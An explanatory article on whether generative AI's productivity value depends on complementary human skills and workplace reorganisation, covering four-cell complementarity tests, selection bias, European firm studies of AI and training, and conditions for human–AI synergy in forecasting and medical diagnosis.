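# Human–AI complementarity in knowledge work: when AI's value depends on human skill and organisation

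## What the claim about complementary skill and organisation says

Human–AI complementarity means that artificial intelligence and the people and organisations that use it each add more value when the other is present. Economists and management scholars developed the idea for earlier technologies, especially computers, and now apply it to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. They ask whether a firm can benefit simply by buying such software, or whether the benefit depends on its staff's skills and how it organises their work.

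The evidence so far shows large productivity gains from AI on single tasks but much smaller gains across firms. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments and puts the gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in trials in real workplaces. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pools studies of many kinds and gives a preferred average of 17%. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), however, about nine in ten executives surveyed reported no effect on productivity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes developers who write much more code with AI but whose releases of new software do not rise as much. Workplace consultant Brian Elliott told the journalist Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, that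 individuals report gains but their companies see hardly any results.

One explanation is that firms have added AI without changing anything else. Executives at a dinner Peck attended suspected this, and said whole workflows might need to be redesigned. *Beyond computation*, an older essay on the business value of computers, argues that computing power had become cheap and the main limit on that value was now managers' ability to invent processes and structures that used it. *IT, Organization and Labor Demand* treats computers, new forms of organisation and skilled workers as a cluster that firms invest in together. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's model Claude, reports that the most valuable uses of generative AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Interviews with a seller's customers are weak evidence on this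 point, because they don't show what the same companies would have gained without reorganising.

The gap between task-level and firm-level gains does not prove the claim either, because other things could produce it. The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that experimenters tell people to use the tool and often train them, whereas employees may use it little or badly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. Such limited use could keep gains small even where staff are skilled. The gap may also be closing. Imas saw signs of AI in the national productivity figures by March 2026, though in November Peck still judged that its effect was not clearly visible there.

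### A weak form and a strong form

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a consulting team finishes 20 client reports a month. Analysts collect the client's figures and draft each report, and a partner checks it and signs it off. If the firm buys an AI tool and changes nothing else, the team finishes 22. Training the analysts to test the AI's statements against the client's data and moving the partner's check to an earlier stage would raise output to 21 without AI and 27 with it. AI therefore adds two reports a month in the old arrangement and six in the new one.

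That is the weak form of the claim, in which human skill and organisation raise the gain from AI. In the strong form, AI adds nothing without them, and the team that only buys the tool stays at 20. It might even do worse. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, asked why foreign firms that copied single features of Japanese management so often failed. They concluded that adopting only some features of a better system can lower performance, because each feature relies on the others. This would happen to the consulting team if the AI filled its drafts with plausible errors and the partner spent the month looking for them.

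Writers on the subject switch between the strong and weak forms of the claim, often within a sentence. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) uses the strong form, attributing to management research the view that technology creates value "only when combined with complementary human and organizational capabilities". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses the weak form for the general principle, saying that the payoff from a technology depends on complementary investments. It then uses the strong form for the history of computers, saying that IT spending from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganised workflows, new skills and decentralised decisions. The OECD's wording can be read either way. It writes that gains from generative AI "hinge on" meaningful collaboration between people and AI, in which the user's expertise and ability to evaluate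 outputs matter.

The two forms must be tested against different evidence. One sound case of AI bringing gains with no change in skills or organisation would refute the strong form, at least as a universal rule. The experiments seem to supply many such cases, but the people in them usually have complements already. They are consultants, law students or programmers with years of training, and the experimenter has usually picked a task with a clear goal and set aside time for it. So the strong form needs to specify which complement is required. The claim that AI brings no gain without some human skill is nearly trivial for work that a person must at least request and accept. The claim that it brings no gain without a redesigned workflow is much stronger, and many of the task experiments already count against it.

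The weak form is harder to test because it concerns the size of one gain relative to another. Supporting it requires showing that AI helped a trained team more than an untrained one, not just that AI helped the team, and the evidence might show otherwise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices tend to gain more from AI than experienced workers on simple tasks, which suggests that AI substitutes for skill on those tasks. They found mixed results on complex tasks. Skill and organisation also need to be tested separately, because experienced analysts might add little to a firm's gain from AI while a better review procedure adds a great deal.

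### Four ideas that share the word

Two inputs or practices are complements in production when each adds more to output if the other is present, as AI and the new procedure did in the example. Human–AI synergy occurs when the analyst with AI performs a piece of work better than either the analyst or the AI alone. A bottleneck is a stage whose limited capacity holds back final output however fast the other stages become. In the consulting firm, it may well be the partner's review, since the partner can check only so many drafts. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to profit from a technology, such as client relationships or data that its rivals lack.

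People who find human augmentation, synergy or complementarity in production often write as though they had found one of the others. Suppose an independent judge gives an analyst's reports 60 points out of 100, the AI's reports 80, and those they produce together 75. Economists and computer scientists call the analyst's 15-point improvement human augmentation, but there is no synergy, because the AI's reports are better without the analyst. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a pooled analysis of experiments with generative AI, found this pattern on average. If training then raised the joint score to 78 without changing what the analyst can do alone, the gain from AI would rise from 15 points to 18. Training and AI would therefore be complements in production, although there would still be no synergy. A finding of no synergy therefore doesn't show that training is useless.

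Complementary assets also raise the separate question of who gets the money. If every consulting firm buys the same tool and drafts faster, clients may demand lower fees. *Symmetry and the Sixth Force* (2024) credits the economist David Teece, the usual reference on this question, with the view that one cannot analyse an industry's profits apart from the complements around it. A firm can therefore have the right skills and workflow, produce more with AI, and earn no more than before.

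### Knowledge work, chatbots and agents

Knowledge work mainly produces information, advice or decisions, such as legal memos, software, forecasts and client reports. Generative AI is directly relevant to this work because large language models produce coherent text and code from instructions in ordinary language. Users can find errors hard to notice, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

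People use these models mainly as chatbots or as agents. With a chatbot, a person asks for something, reads the answer, and decides what to do next. The analyst might paste in interview notes, ask for a summary, correct it and ask again. An agent receives a goal and carries out many steps towards it, using tools such as a web browser or the firm's files, before returning a result. If the analyst asked for the whole client report, an agent could fetch the figures, run the calculations, draft the text and revise it overnight. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, make a similar distinction in programming between assistants, which suggest code as the engineer works, and agents, which complete long tasks with some autonomy.

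The shift to agents changes which skills people need. A chatbot user sees every intermediate answer, whereas someone who delegates to an agent must specify the goal well at the start and then judge a large finished product, perhaps several at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is an extreme case because it develops AI and has built its own workflows around it. Still, its experience is a reason to be careful about applying the results of older experiments to agents, since most of those experiments gave people a chatbot or a coding assistant. A skill that made little difference when an analyst corrected one paragraph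 at a time may matter more when the analyst has to judge a long finished report.

### Gains on a task and gains for the firm

A task-level gain is an improvement in one piece of work, such as a faster or better draft. A firm-level gain is an improvement in what the whole firm produces or earns. As a percentage, the firm-level gain is usually smaller simply because each task is only part of the work. If a client report takes 40 hours, 10 of them spent on drafting, and AI halves the drafting time, the total falls to 35 hours, a saving of 12.5%.

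Whether even that improves the firm's results depends on how the analysts use the five free hours. They may start another report, which helps only if the partner has time to check it and a client wants it. They may polish the existing report, which raises its quality but leaves the number of reports and the fees unchanged. Or they may spend the hours in meetings. A study of drafting speed would still be correct in each case, but it wouldn't have measured the firm's results. The choice of task matters too. Over 70% of the experimental studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, which lack much of what makes a client report difficult, namely vague goals and parts that depend on one another.

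### How a study can show cause and effect

Teams that use AI may do better than other teams for reasons unrelated to AI. Perhaps the best-run teams adopt new tools first. Researchers have several ways of dealing with this problem.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the AI. If the consulting firm draws lots among its analysts, the two groups will differ at the outset only by luck, and with enough analysts those differences average out. Any later difference in their reports is then an effect of having AI. Experimenters can do this in a laboratory, where they control the task and the conditions, or in a working firm, where they have less control but observe real work. A result from either setting may not carry over to another firm, another task or a newer model.

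When AI was not assigned at random, researchers can compare adopters with teams that don't use AI but are similar in size, type of client and past output. A stronger version follows both groups over time. If adopters go from 20 reports a month to 25 while similar teams without AI go from 20 to 23, the researchers attribute two of the extra reports to AI, on the assumption that the other three would have come anyway. Chen and Stratton use this method, which economists call difference-in-differences, to study several hundred firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It assumes that early adopters would have followed the same path as late adopters and non-adopters without AI, which no data can fully confirm. They defend this assumption by arguing that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer in some firms than in others, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how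 fast the firm is growing. However, a firm that approves software quickly may do other things quickly too. Coupé and Wu found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies without random assignment, so a reader comparing two results should check the study designs before looking for other explanations.

When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, an instrumental variable can help estimate its effect. This is something that makes people more likely to use AI and affects their output only through that use. Suppose a firm hands out licences by lottery, and 60% of the winners use AI, compared with 20% of the losers, who use private accounts. If winners finish 4% more reports on average, that 4% comes from the additional 40% of winners who use AI because they got a licence. Dividing 4% by 0.4 gives an average effect of 10% for these people. Imas lists an instrumental-variable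 estimate from three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, in which those using the AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for review). The method fails if the instrument also affects output in another way. If the firm gave every lottery winner a day of training as well as a licence, the 10% would combine the effects of AI and training.

If a firm assigns AI licences by lottery and changes nothing else, even a well-run trial measures only the gain from AI with the firm's existing skills and routines. To test for complementarity, such as whether training raises that gain, the firm would have to assign training by lottery too, so that some analysts received only AI, some only training, some both and some neither.

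## Complements in production and how to test for them

Milgrom and Roberts, who asked why firms failed when they copied single features of Japanese management, also gave economists their standard definition of complements in production. It compares what one change adds to output when a second change is absent with what it adds when the second is present. Let F stand for a firm's output, with two numbers in brackets for the changes the firm has made, AI first and a redesigned workflow second. F(1,0) is then output with AI in the old workflow, and F(0,0) is output with neither change. AI and the redesign are complements if

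F(1,1) − F(0,1) ≥ F(1,0) − F(0,0).

The left side is AI's gain in the redesigned workflow, and the right side is its gain in the old one. Checking the inequality requires all four outputs, hence the name four-cell test. These invented figures pass it:

| | Old workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 100 | 103 |
| **AI** | 102 | 115 |

AI adds 2 in the old workflow and 12 in the redesigned one. The difference of 10 is the interaction, the part of the joint gain that neither change produces by itself. Without it, the separate gains of 2 and 3 would bring output to 105. The interaction is also 10 when calculated from the gains of the redesign, which adds 3 without AI and 13 with it.

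Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. This means that the two matched arrangements (both changes, or neither) together produce at least as much as the two mixed ones. In the table, the matched arrangements sum to 215 and the mixed ones to 205. The definition suits changes that a firm can't make by degrees, because it needs no assumption about what a partial change would achieve. For example, a consulting team either moves the partner's check to an earlier stage or leaves it where it is. For things that do come in degrees, such as euros spent on training, the equivalent condition is that an extra euro adds at least as much to output when the firm uses more AI as when it uses less.

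Two changes whose gains add up also satisfy the inequality, because it allows the two sides to be equal. Researchers testing for complementarity therefore look for an interaction above zero. A negative interaction means the changes are substitutes, as might happen if training and AI prevented the same errors. The weak form of the complementarity claim needs only a positive interaction. The strong form also needs AI to add nothing in the old workflow, which is not the case in the table, where AI alone raises output from 100 to 102.

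Whether a test finds an interaction between AI and a workflow redesign can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a firm produces 100 units with neither change, 110 with AI, 120 with the redesign and 132 with both. AI adds 10 units in the old workflow and 12 in the new one, an interaction of 2 units, but its gain is 10% in both. Economists usually estimate effects in percentages, by taking the logarithm of output, and would find no interaction here. The choice doesn't change the conclusion from the table, where AI's gain rises from 2% to nearly 12%.

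### Why trying one change at a time can mislead

Suppose AI costs 4 and the redesign costs 6, in the same units as output. AI alone raises output by 2, so the firm loses 2. The redesign alone raises output by 3, so the firm loses 3. Together they raise output by 15 at a cost of 10, so the firm gains 5. A careful firm might try AI in one office and the redesign in another, find that both trials lose money, and drop both ideas. If it added up the two results, it would expect the combination to lose 5, which is 10 below the actual result. That difference is the interaction between AI and the redesign, which neither trial could have measured.

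Without a new workflow, AI raises this firm's output, but by less than it costs. Once the firm has both changes, it has no reason to give up either. Dropping AI would save 4 and reduce output by 12, while going back to the old workflow would save 6 and reduce output by 13. A firm with neither change and a firm with both would therefore each be worse off after any single change, although the firm with both is better off by 5. To move from neither to both, a firm must make the two changes together or accept a loss for a while. If it has already bought AI and is losing 2, adding the redesign improves its position by 7. Economists call a related pattern, in which measured productivity falls and later rises, the productivity J-curve.

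Complementarity also affects how firms respond to prices. With the redesign still costing 6, adopting both is profitable once AI costs less than 9. If the price of AI drops from 10 to 8, the firm should go from making neither change to making both, even though the redesign is no cheaper and AI alone would still lose 6. This gives researchers a second kind of evidence to look for, because when a technology gets cheaper, firms should invest at least as much as before in whatever complements it.

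The argument about single trials is easy to misuse, because a vendor whose tool fails a trial can always blame the customer's workflow. If the pair had produced only 105, the separate trials would have given the same results, and the firm would have lost 5 by adopting both. Failed single trials are consistent with a profitable pair but are not evidence for one, and only a trial of the pair can show whether it is profitable. A positive interaction does not guarantee a profit either. If the pair produced 108, the interaction would be 3 and the firm would still lose 2.

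### Tests on steel lines and computers

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (1997) is the best-known early test. Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi collected monthly records from 36 finishing lines, owned by 17 companies, that treat rolled steel. The lines all did the same kind of work, so the researchers could compare their productivity by the share of scheduled time each was running. Traditional lines had narrow jobs, strict work rules, hourly pay and close supervision. Others combined incentive pay with teams, flexible job assignments, employment security and training. The lines with the fullest set of these newer practices ran for about 6.7 percentage points more of their scheduled time than the traditional ones. Introducing a practice by itself made little or no difference.

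This is close to what complementarity predicts, but the study could not test every combination of practices. It covered seven areas of personnel policy, which gives 128 possible combinations if each area is either traditional or new, and it had only 36 lines. The researchers therefore grouped the lines into four systems, from the most traditional to the most innovative, and compared the systems. The results support the view that the practices work as a package, but do not show which pairs of practices matter. Lines that changed from one system to another also improved, which makes permanent differences between plants, such as better equipment, a less likely explanation. Managers may still have improved other things at the same time as they changed personnel practices.

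Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt added technology to the test in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They combined records of computer investment at roughly 300 large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to rely more on teams, give employees more authority and employ more educated staff. Computers also contributed more to output at firms organised in this way.

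*Beyond the Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1998) had earlier made such a comparison by sorting firms into four groups, according to their computer investment and how decentralised their work was. Firms that combined heavy computer investment with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither, while firms that bought computers but kept the old organisation could do worse than firms with neither. This goes further than the strong form of the claim, since the technology alone appears to reduce productivity. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitt had computer data for several years but had surveyed organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, so they could not observe whether a firm's computers became more productive after it reorganised.

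In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared European workplaces owned by American multinationals with other workplaces in the same industries, so that both groups faced similar markets. The American multinationals earned twice the productivity return on IT that domestic firms did, according to IESE Insight's *How to put AI to work in your organization*, an article based on a 2026 talk by Sadun. Bloom and colleagues also followed British workplaces through takeovers and found that IT became more productive after an American multinational bought a workplace, but not after a multinational from another country did. This is better evidence than a comparison of firms at one moment, because a takeover changes how a workplace is run while leaving much else in place. However, buyers choose their targets, and new owners may bring customers, money and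 products as well as management methods.

To find out what the American owners did differently, the three economists surveyed management practices across Europe. They traced most of the advantage to how American firms managed people, including how they hired, promoted and rewarded them. Sadun's slides, *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI*, also list flexibility and decentralisation. Sadun expects management to matter at least as much for AI, because AI has a wider range of uses. This is a reasonable extrapolation from an older technology, but the IT results don't test it. They also don't show how much a European firm would gain by copying only the American rules on promotion, which may depend on other features of American firms.

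### Why practices found together need not be complements

In all of these studies, firms chose their own practices. Well-managed firms may adopt both AI and a new workflow because they keep up with most new ideas, and they may be more productive for the same reason. Suppose that at every firm AI adds 2, the redesign adds 3, and the two together add 5. Without either change, ordinary firms produce 100 and well-managed firms produce 110. If the well-managed firms make both changes and the ordinary firms make one or none, a researcher will record the figures in the table above: 100 with neither change, 102 with AI alone, 103 with the redesign alone and 115 with both. These figures show an apparent interaction of 10, but the true interaction is zero, and any firm that copied the well-managed ones would lose 5 after paying for both changes.

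Selection can also hide complementarity. Suppose the interaction really is 10, but the firms making both changes are in trouble and desperate to recover. They start from 90, gain 15 and reach 105, and the apparent interaction disappears. Also, when two changes are strong complements, most firms will have either both or neither. The few that adopt AI alone probably do so for an unusual reason, such as a type of work in which AI needs no redesign. Their results will look good for that reason, which makes redesign seem less important than it is for a typical firm.

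Susan Athey and Scott Stern analysed these biases in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complementarity in Organizational Design* (1998). The two usual tests are whether firms adopt the practices together and whether the combination is unusually productive. Both can fail if firms differ in ways the researcher can't see, such as how much they benefit from a practice or how cheaply they can adopt it. Athey and Stern proposed estimating firms' adoption decisions together with the effects on output. This requires something that shifts the adoption of each practice separately and has no other connection with productivity.

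Testing whether AI and training are complements requires a separate source of variation in each. Slow legal approval might delay AI at some firms for reasons unrelated to their performance, and a subsidy might make training cheaper only in some regions. A researcher could then compare firms affected by the delay, the subsidy, both or neither. The delay alone would not be enough, because firms would still choose how much to train.

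Randomly assigning both changes meets the requirement directly. Sadun's slides call for such experiments, which vary organisational conditions as well as access to the technology. They need many participants because the interaction is the difference between AI's gain with redesign and its gain without, and each gain is estimated from only half the sample. If 400 analysts are enough to measure AI's gain with a certain precision, a four-cell trial needs 1,600 to measure the interaction equally precisely. If the interaction is only half as large as AI's gain, detecting it as reliably takes 6,400. A firm can also rarely redesign one analyst's workflow without changing their colleagues' work, so it usually has to assign whole teams, and it has far fewer teams than analysts.

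A study of a large Colombian bank, described by Sadun, shows what researchers can learn without the fourth cell. The bank introduced apps that automated routine transactions, reaching different branches at different times, and promised not to dismiss anyone. It wanted staff to use the time saved for complex work such as loans to small businesses. Productivity rose, but few employees moved to the complex work, and long-serving employees were especially unlikely to. When the bank later introduced an incentive for the new tasks, the gap between long-serving and newer staff closed. The study covers branches with neither change, with the apps alone, and with both, but none with the incentive alone. The same incentive might have moved staff to complex work without the apps, so the results don't establish that the apps and the incentive are complements.

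### AI and training in European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) looks for complementarity with AI itself. It matches the European Investment Bank's annual firm survey with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses big data analytics and AI in its operations, a much wider category than generative AI. By this measure, 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones use AI.

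Aldasoro and colleagues use an instrumental variable to address selection into AI. They match each European firm with American firms in the same sector that are similar in size, innovation, investment, management practices and use of external finance. The instrument is the share of those American firms that use AI. An Italian machinery maker, for instance, is assigned the adoption rate of comparable American machinery makers, which should reflect how useful AI is to such a firm but not anything peculiar to Italy. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% on average. They find no fall in employment and attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more capital to work with. Medium and large firms benefit much more than small ones.

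They also find that AI's effect is larger at firms that invest more in training or in software and data, though how much larger is less clear. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that AI's effect on productivity grows by 5.9% with each additional percentage point that a firm spends on training, and by 2.4% with each additional point for software and data. Taken literally, the training figure would raise AI's effect from 4% to about 4.2%. If 5.9 instead means percentage points, the effect would rise from 4% to 9.9%. The second reading is more plausible, because researchers who estimate effects on the logarithm of productivity normally get an interaction that adds percentage points to AI's effect. Slashdot also describes the complementary investments as enormously important, which would make little sense for a change of 0.2 points. But the two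 readings differ by a factor of about 25, so neither is a sound basis for a training budget until it is known which is right.

Even on the larger reading, the figures don't show that training matters more than twice as much as software and data. Firms usually spend little on training, so one percentage point can be a big change. In the 2023 round of the same survey, the average firm spent about €8,200 on training and €376,000 on land and equipment. If the percentage point refers to a share of investment, it would raise a typical training budget by nearly half. A fairer comparison would measure the effect of the same proportional increase in each type of spending.

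The instrument doesn't establish whether training causes the larger gain from AI. The study has firms in all four cells (with and without AI, with more and less training), but only AI use has an outside source of variation, the adoption rate of similar American firms. Each European firm's managers still decide how much to train. Suppose AI adds 8% at well-managed firms and 2% at the rest, whatever they spend on training. If the well-managed firms also train more, a researcher with a perfect instrument for AI will correctly find that AI adds more at firms that train more. But a badly managed firm that doubled its training budget would still gain only 2% from AI.

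Aldasoro and colleagues' instrument is not perfect for AI either. They construct it from the European firm's own sector, size, innovation and management, any of which could raise productivity without AI. They control for country, sector, year and several financial variables, and using American adoption rates removes influences that exist only in Europe, but not those common to both continents. If innovative firms everywhere adopt AI early and are more productive for other reasons, an innovative European firm will be matched to firms with high AI adoption and will be more productive even if AI has no effect. The 4% estimate is therefore more credible than a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, but less credible than one from a randomised trial. The estimated interaction with training has the same problem, and a further one because firms choose whether to train.

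The published summary of *AI adoption, productivity and employment* says that investment in software, data and training "can support" the gains from AI. The abstract goes further and calls such investment critical to obtaining them in full. Both are weak forms of the complementarity claim. Neither implies that AI adds nothing at firms that don't train, and the evidence gives no reason to think so.

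A second study based on the same survey, *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2024), reaches the opposite conclusion about training. It examined firms in 25 EU countries, the United Kingdom and the United States that adopted at least one of several technologies between 2018 and 2023, including robots, 3D printers, connected devices and digital platforms as well as AI and big data analytics. In 2023 adopters spent €320 per employee on training, compared with €180 at other firms. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to firm size, because larger firms both train more and adopt more technology. A researcher who looked only at whether adoption and training occur together would take the difference as a sign of complementarity.

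They then followed about 11,400 firms over time, using difference-in-differences. After adoption, training per employee fell relative to firms that had adopted nothing, by 11.3% of its earlier average after two years and 13.8% after three. These estimates are not very precise and are significant only at the 10% level. Adopters became more likely to offer some training, but those that did spent less per employee. When the researchers split the technologies into two groups, the decline came from the group containing AI, connected devices, platforms and virtual reality. Robots, drones and 3D printers had no clear effect.

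A fall in training spending could mean that technology and training are substitutes, but it could also mean that training had become cheaper, for example because firms had moved courses online. Brunello and colleagues therefore also estimated how output depends on labour, capital, materials, technology adoption, accumulated training per employee, and the product of adoption and training. The product would have a positive effect if adoption and training were complements and a negative effect if they were substitutes. They found that adoption and training each raised productivity, but that the product had a negative effect, meaning that training added less to output at firms that had adopted the technologies. Two explanations they suggest are that the tasks left to employees become simpler, and that firms find it easier to hire people with the new skills than to train existing staff.

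This second test also relies on assumptions. Brunello and colleagues can't observe how efficient each firm is, so they infer it from how much material the firm buys, given its capital, training and technology. They estimate material costs for 41% of the sample because the accounts did not provide them. They also treat adoption as a decision the firm made a year earlier, which doesn't help if managers adopted technology because they expected a good year.

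The two studies share an author, Christoph Weiss, but differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Brunello and colleagues estimated the interaction for all the technologies together, so their result may reflect connected devices or platforms more than AI. They measured training as a stock built up over years, and looked at output after accounting for capital and materials. Aldasoro and colleagues studied AI separately and looked at output per worker, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. Both results may be right if training in how to use AI raises AI's value, while general training loses some of its value once software handles the tasks it covered. The survey records how much firms spend on training but not what they teach, so its data can't separate the two kinds of training. A subsidy for AI training offered to randomly chosen firms, some already using AI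 and some not, would show whether such training is worth more in firms that use AI.

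## When a person and an AI together outperform either alone

Experiments can show how well staff work with AI on a given task, which the European firm surveys don't. Most experiments test only for human augmentation, by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Testing for human–AI synergy also requires a score for the AI working alone.

Suppose an analyst at the consulting firm predicts which of a client's customers will renew their contracts. The analyst alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 90%, and the analyst using the AI 85%. A trial that compared only the analyst with and without AI would show a gain of 15 percentage points, but not the further 5 points the firm would gain by using the AI's predictions unchanged.

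### How often the person must choose correctly

Synergy requires the person to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and to recognise enough of those cases. To see how much skill this takes, suppose now that the analyst alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 85%. The analyst makes a prediction, looks at the AI's and, if the two differ, chooses between them. The table divides 100 predictions under two assumptions. With independent errors, the AI is as likely to be wrong about the customers the analyst misjudges as about any others. With overlapping errors, both are wrong about the same 12 customers.

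| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 77 |
| Only the analyst right | 12 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |
| **Disagreements** | 29 | 11 |
| **Share of disagreements the analyst must get right to match the AI** | 59% | 73% |
| **Highest possible accuracy** | 97% | 88% |

If their errors are independent, the analyst and the AI agree on the right answer in 68 of 100 cases and disagree in 29. To match the AI's 85 correct predictions, the analyst must choose correctly in 17 of the 29 disagreements, or 59%. Choosing by coin toss would settle half of them correctly on average and bring accuracy to 82.5%, still above the 80% the analyst achieves alone. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, augmentation therefore requires no skill at choosing between their answers, while synergy does require it.

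With overlapping errors, the analyst and the AI are each as accurate as before but disagree only 11 times. The analyst must now choose correctly in 8 of the 11 cases, or 73%, to match the AI. Even perfect choices would produce only 88% accuracy, because the analyst can't find the right answer by choosing between two wrong ones. The general formula for the required share is

½ × (1 + the AI's lead in accuracy ÷ the rate of disagreement).

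The AI leads by 5 points in both columns, so the required share rises only because disagreements become rarer. If the analyst and the AI disagreed in only 5% of cases, the analyst would have to settle every disagreement correctly to match the AI, and synergy would be impossible.

Overlapping errors seem to be common, at least in forecasting. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a public set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The overlapping errors in the table have a correlation of about 0.63. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because everyone gets unforeseeable events wrong. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation in both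 sets, but cautiously combining the human and model forecasts then improved on the best use of the human forecasts by at most about 6%.

A firm can also check for synergy by looking at the cases in which its staff overrule the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that, if the AI is more accurate than staff and staff keep any answer on which both agree, synergy occurs exactly when staff are right more often than wrong in overruling it. An analyst who overrules the AI 10 times in 100 and is right 6 times raises accuracy from 85% to 87%. Overruling it at random would not produce synergy, because the analyst would be right in only 41% of those cases with independent errors and 27% with overlapping ones.

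Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided. Synergy occurred in three studies, all of which had clinicians who were more accurate alone than the AI. It did not occur in the other four, where the AI was more accurate. In one of these four, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, which was right 80% of the time on its own. The radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer in 440 cases, and were right in only 202.

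The researchers call such failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that these clinicians lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. The radiologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times. The other three failures follow the same pattern. The clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Five of the seven studies also used simulated AI, and experiments designed to study misplaced reliance are better evidence on its causes.

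*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that any fixed rule for combining a person's and an AI's predictions into a yes-or-no answer, such as always taking the more confident one, can do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exceptions are rules that almost always follow the same one. This holds even if both give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a rule may still work well for a particular firm, but the firm would need records of past predictions to find out. A safer arrangement is for one of the two to correct only the other's obvious errors.

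The analyst may also become too confident when the AI agrees with them. If both base their predictions on a customer's recent complaints, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but the analyst may treat it as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. In a numerical example, once the person already has more than three-quarters of the information the AI uses, the two together cannot outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, however capable the AI is. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always benefit from the AI. The result applies to an idealised decision-maker, but it suggests that staff should know what information the AI has used as well as how accurate it is.

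### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers in October 2026. On average, people using generative AI performed better than people without it (augmentation), by 0.53 on the Hedges' g scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the effects, also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did not show synergy on average, because they performed worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

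Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread between individual results, lets researchers combine studies that measure different things, such as test scores and error rates. If reports written with AI average 65 points, reports written without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, the difference is 0.5. With 20 people in each group, the correction reduces this to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

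A g of 0.53 means an improvement of about half a standard deviation, not a 53% rise in output. The same 5-point improvement would give a g of only 0.2 if the standard deviation were 25, so an experiment on very similar people can produce a larger g than one on a varied group even when AI helps both equally. Adding 0.53 and 0.35 doesn't show how far AI alone outperforms people, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments, and in some of them the person outperformed the AI.

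The experiments differ so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. About 93% of the variation in the augmentation results and 94% in the synergy results reflects differences between studies rather than chance. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall against the better performer from 0.35 to 0.20, but it remains statistically significant. The 0.53 gain may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. The synergy test is slightly too strict when the person and the AI are nearly equal, because whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck.

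AI agents carried out most of this work. They collected 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for a full reading, accepted 420 papers and extracted the numbers. At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers and had a second agent, built on a different company's model, check another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the numbers, although different models may share errors. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers is probably a more serious limit, because publication takes time and many of the results therefore concern older models.

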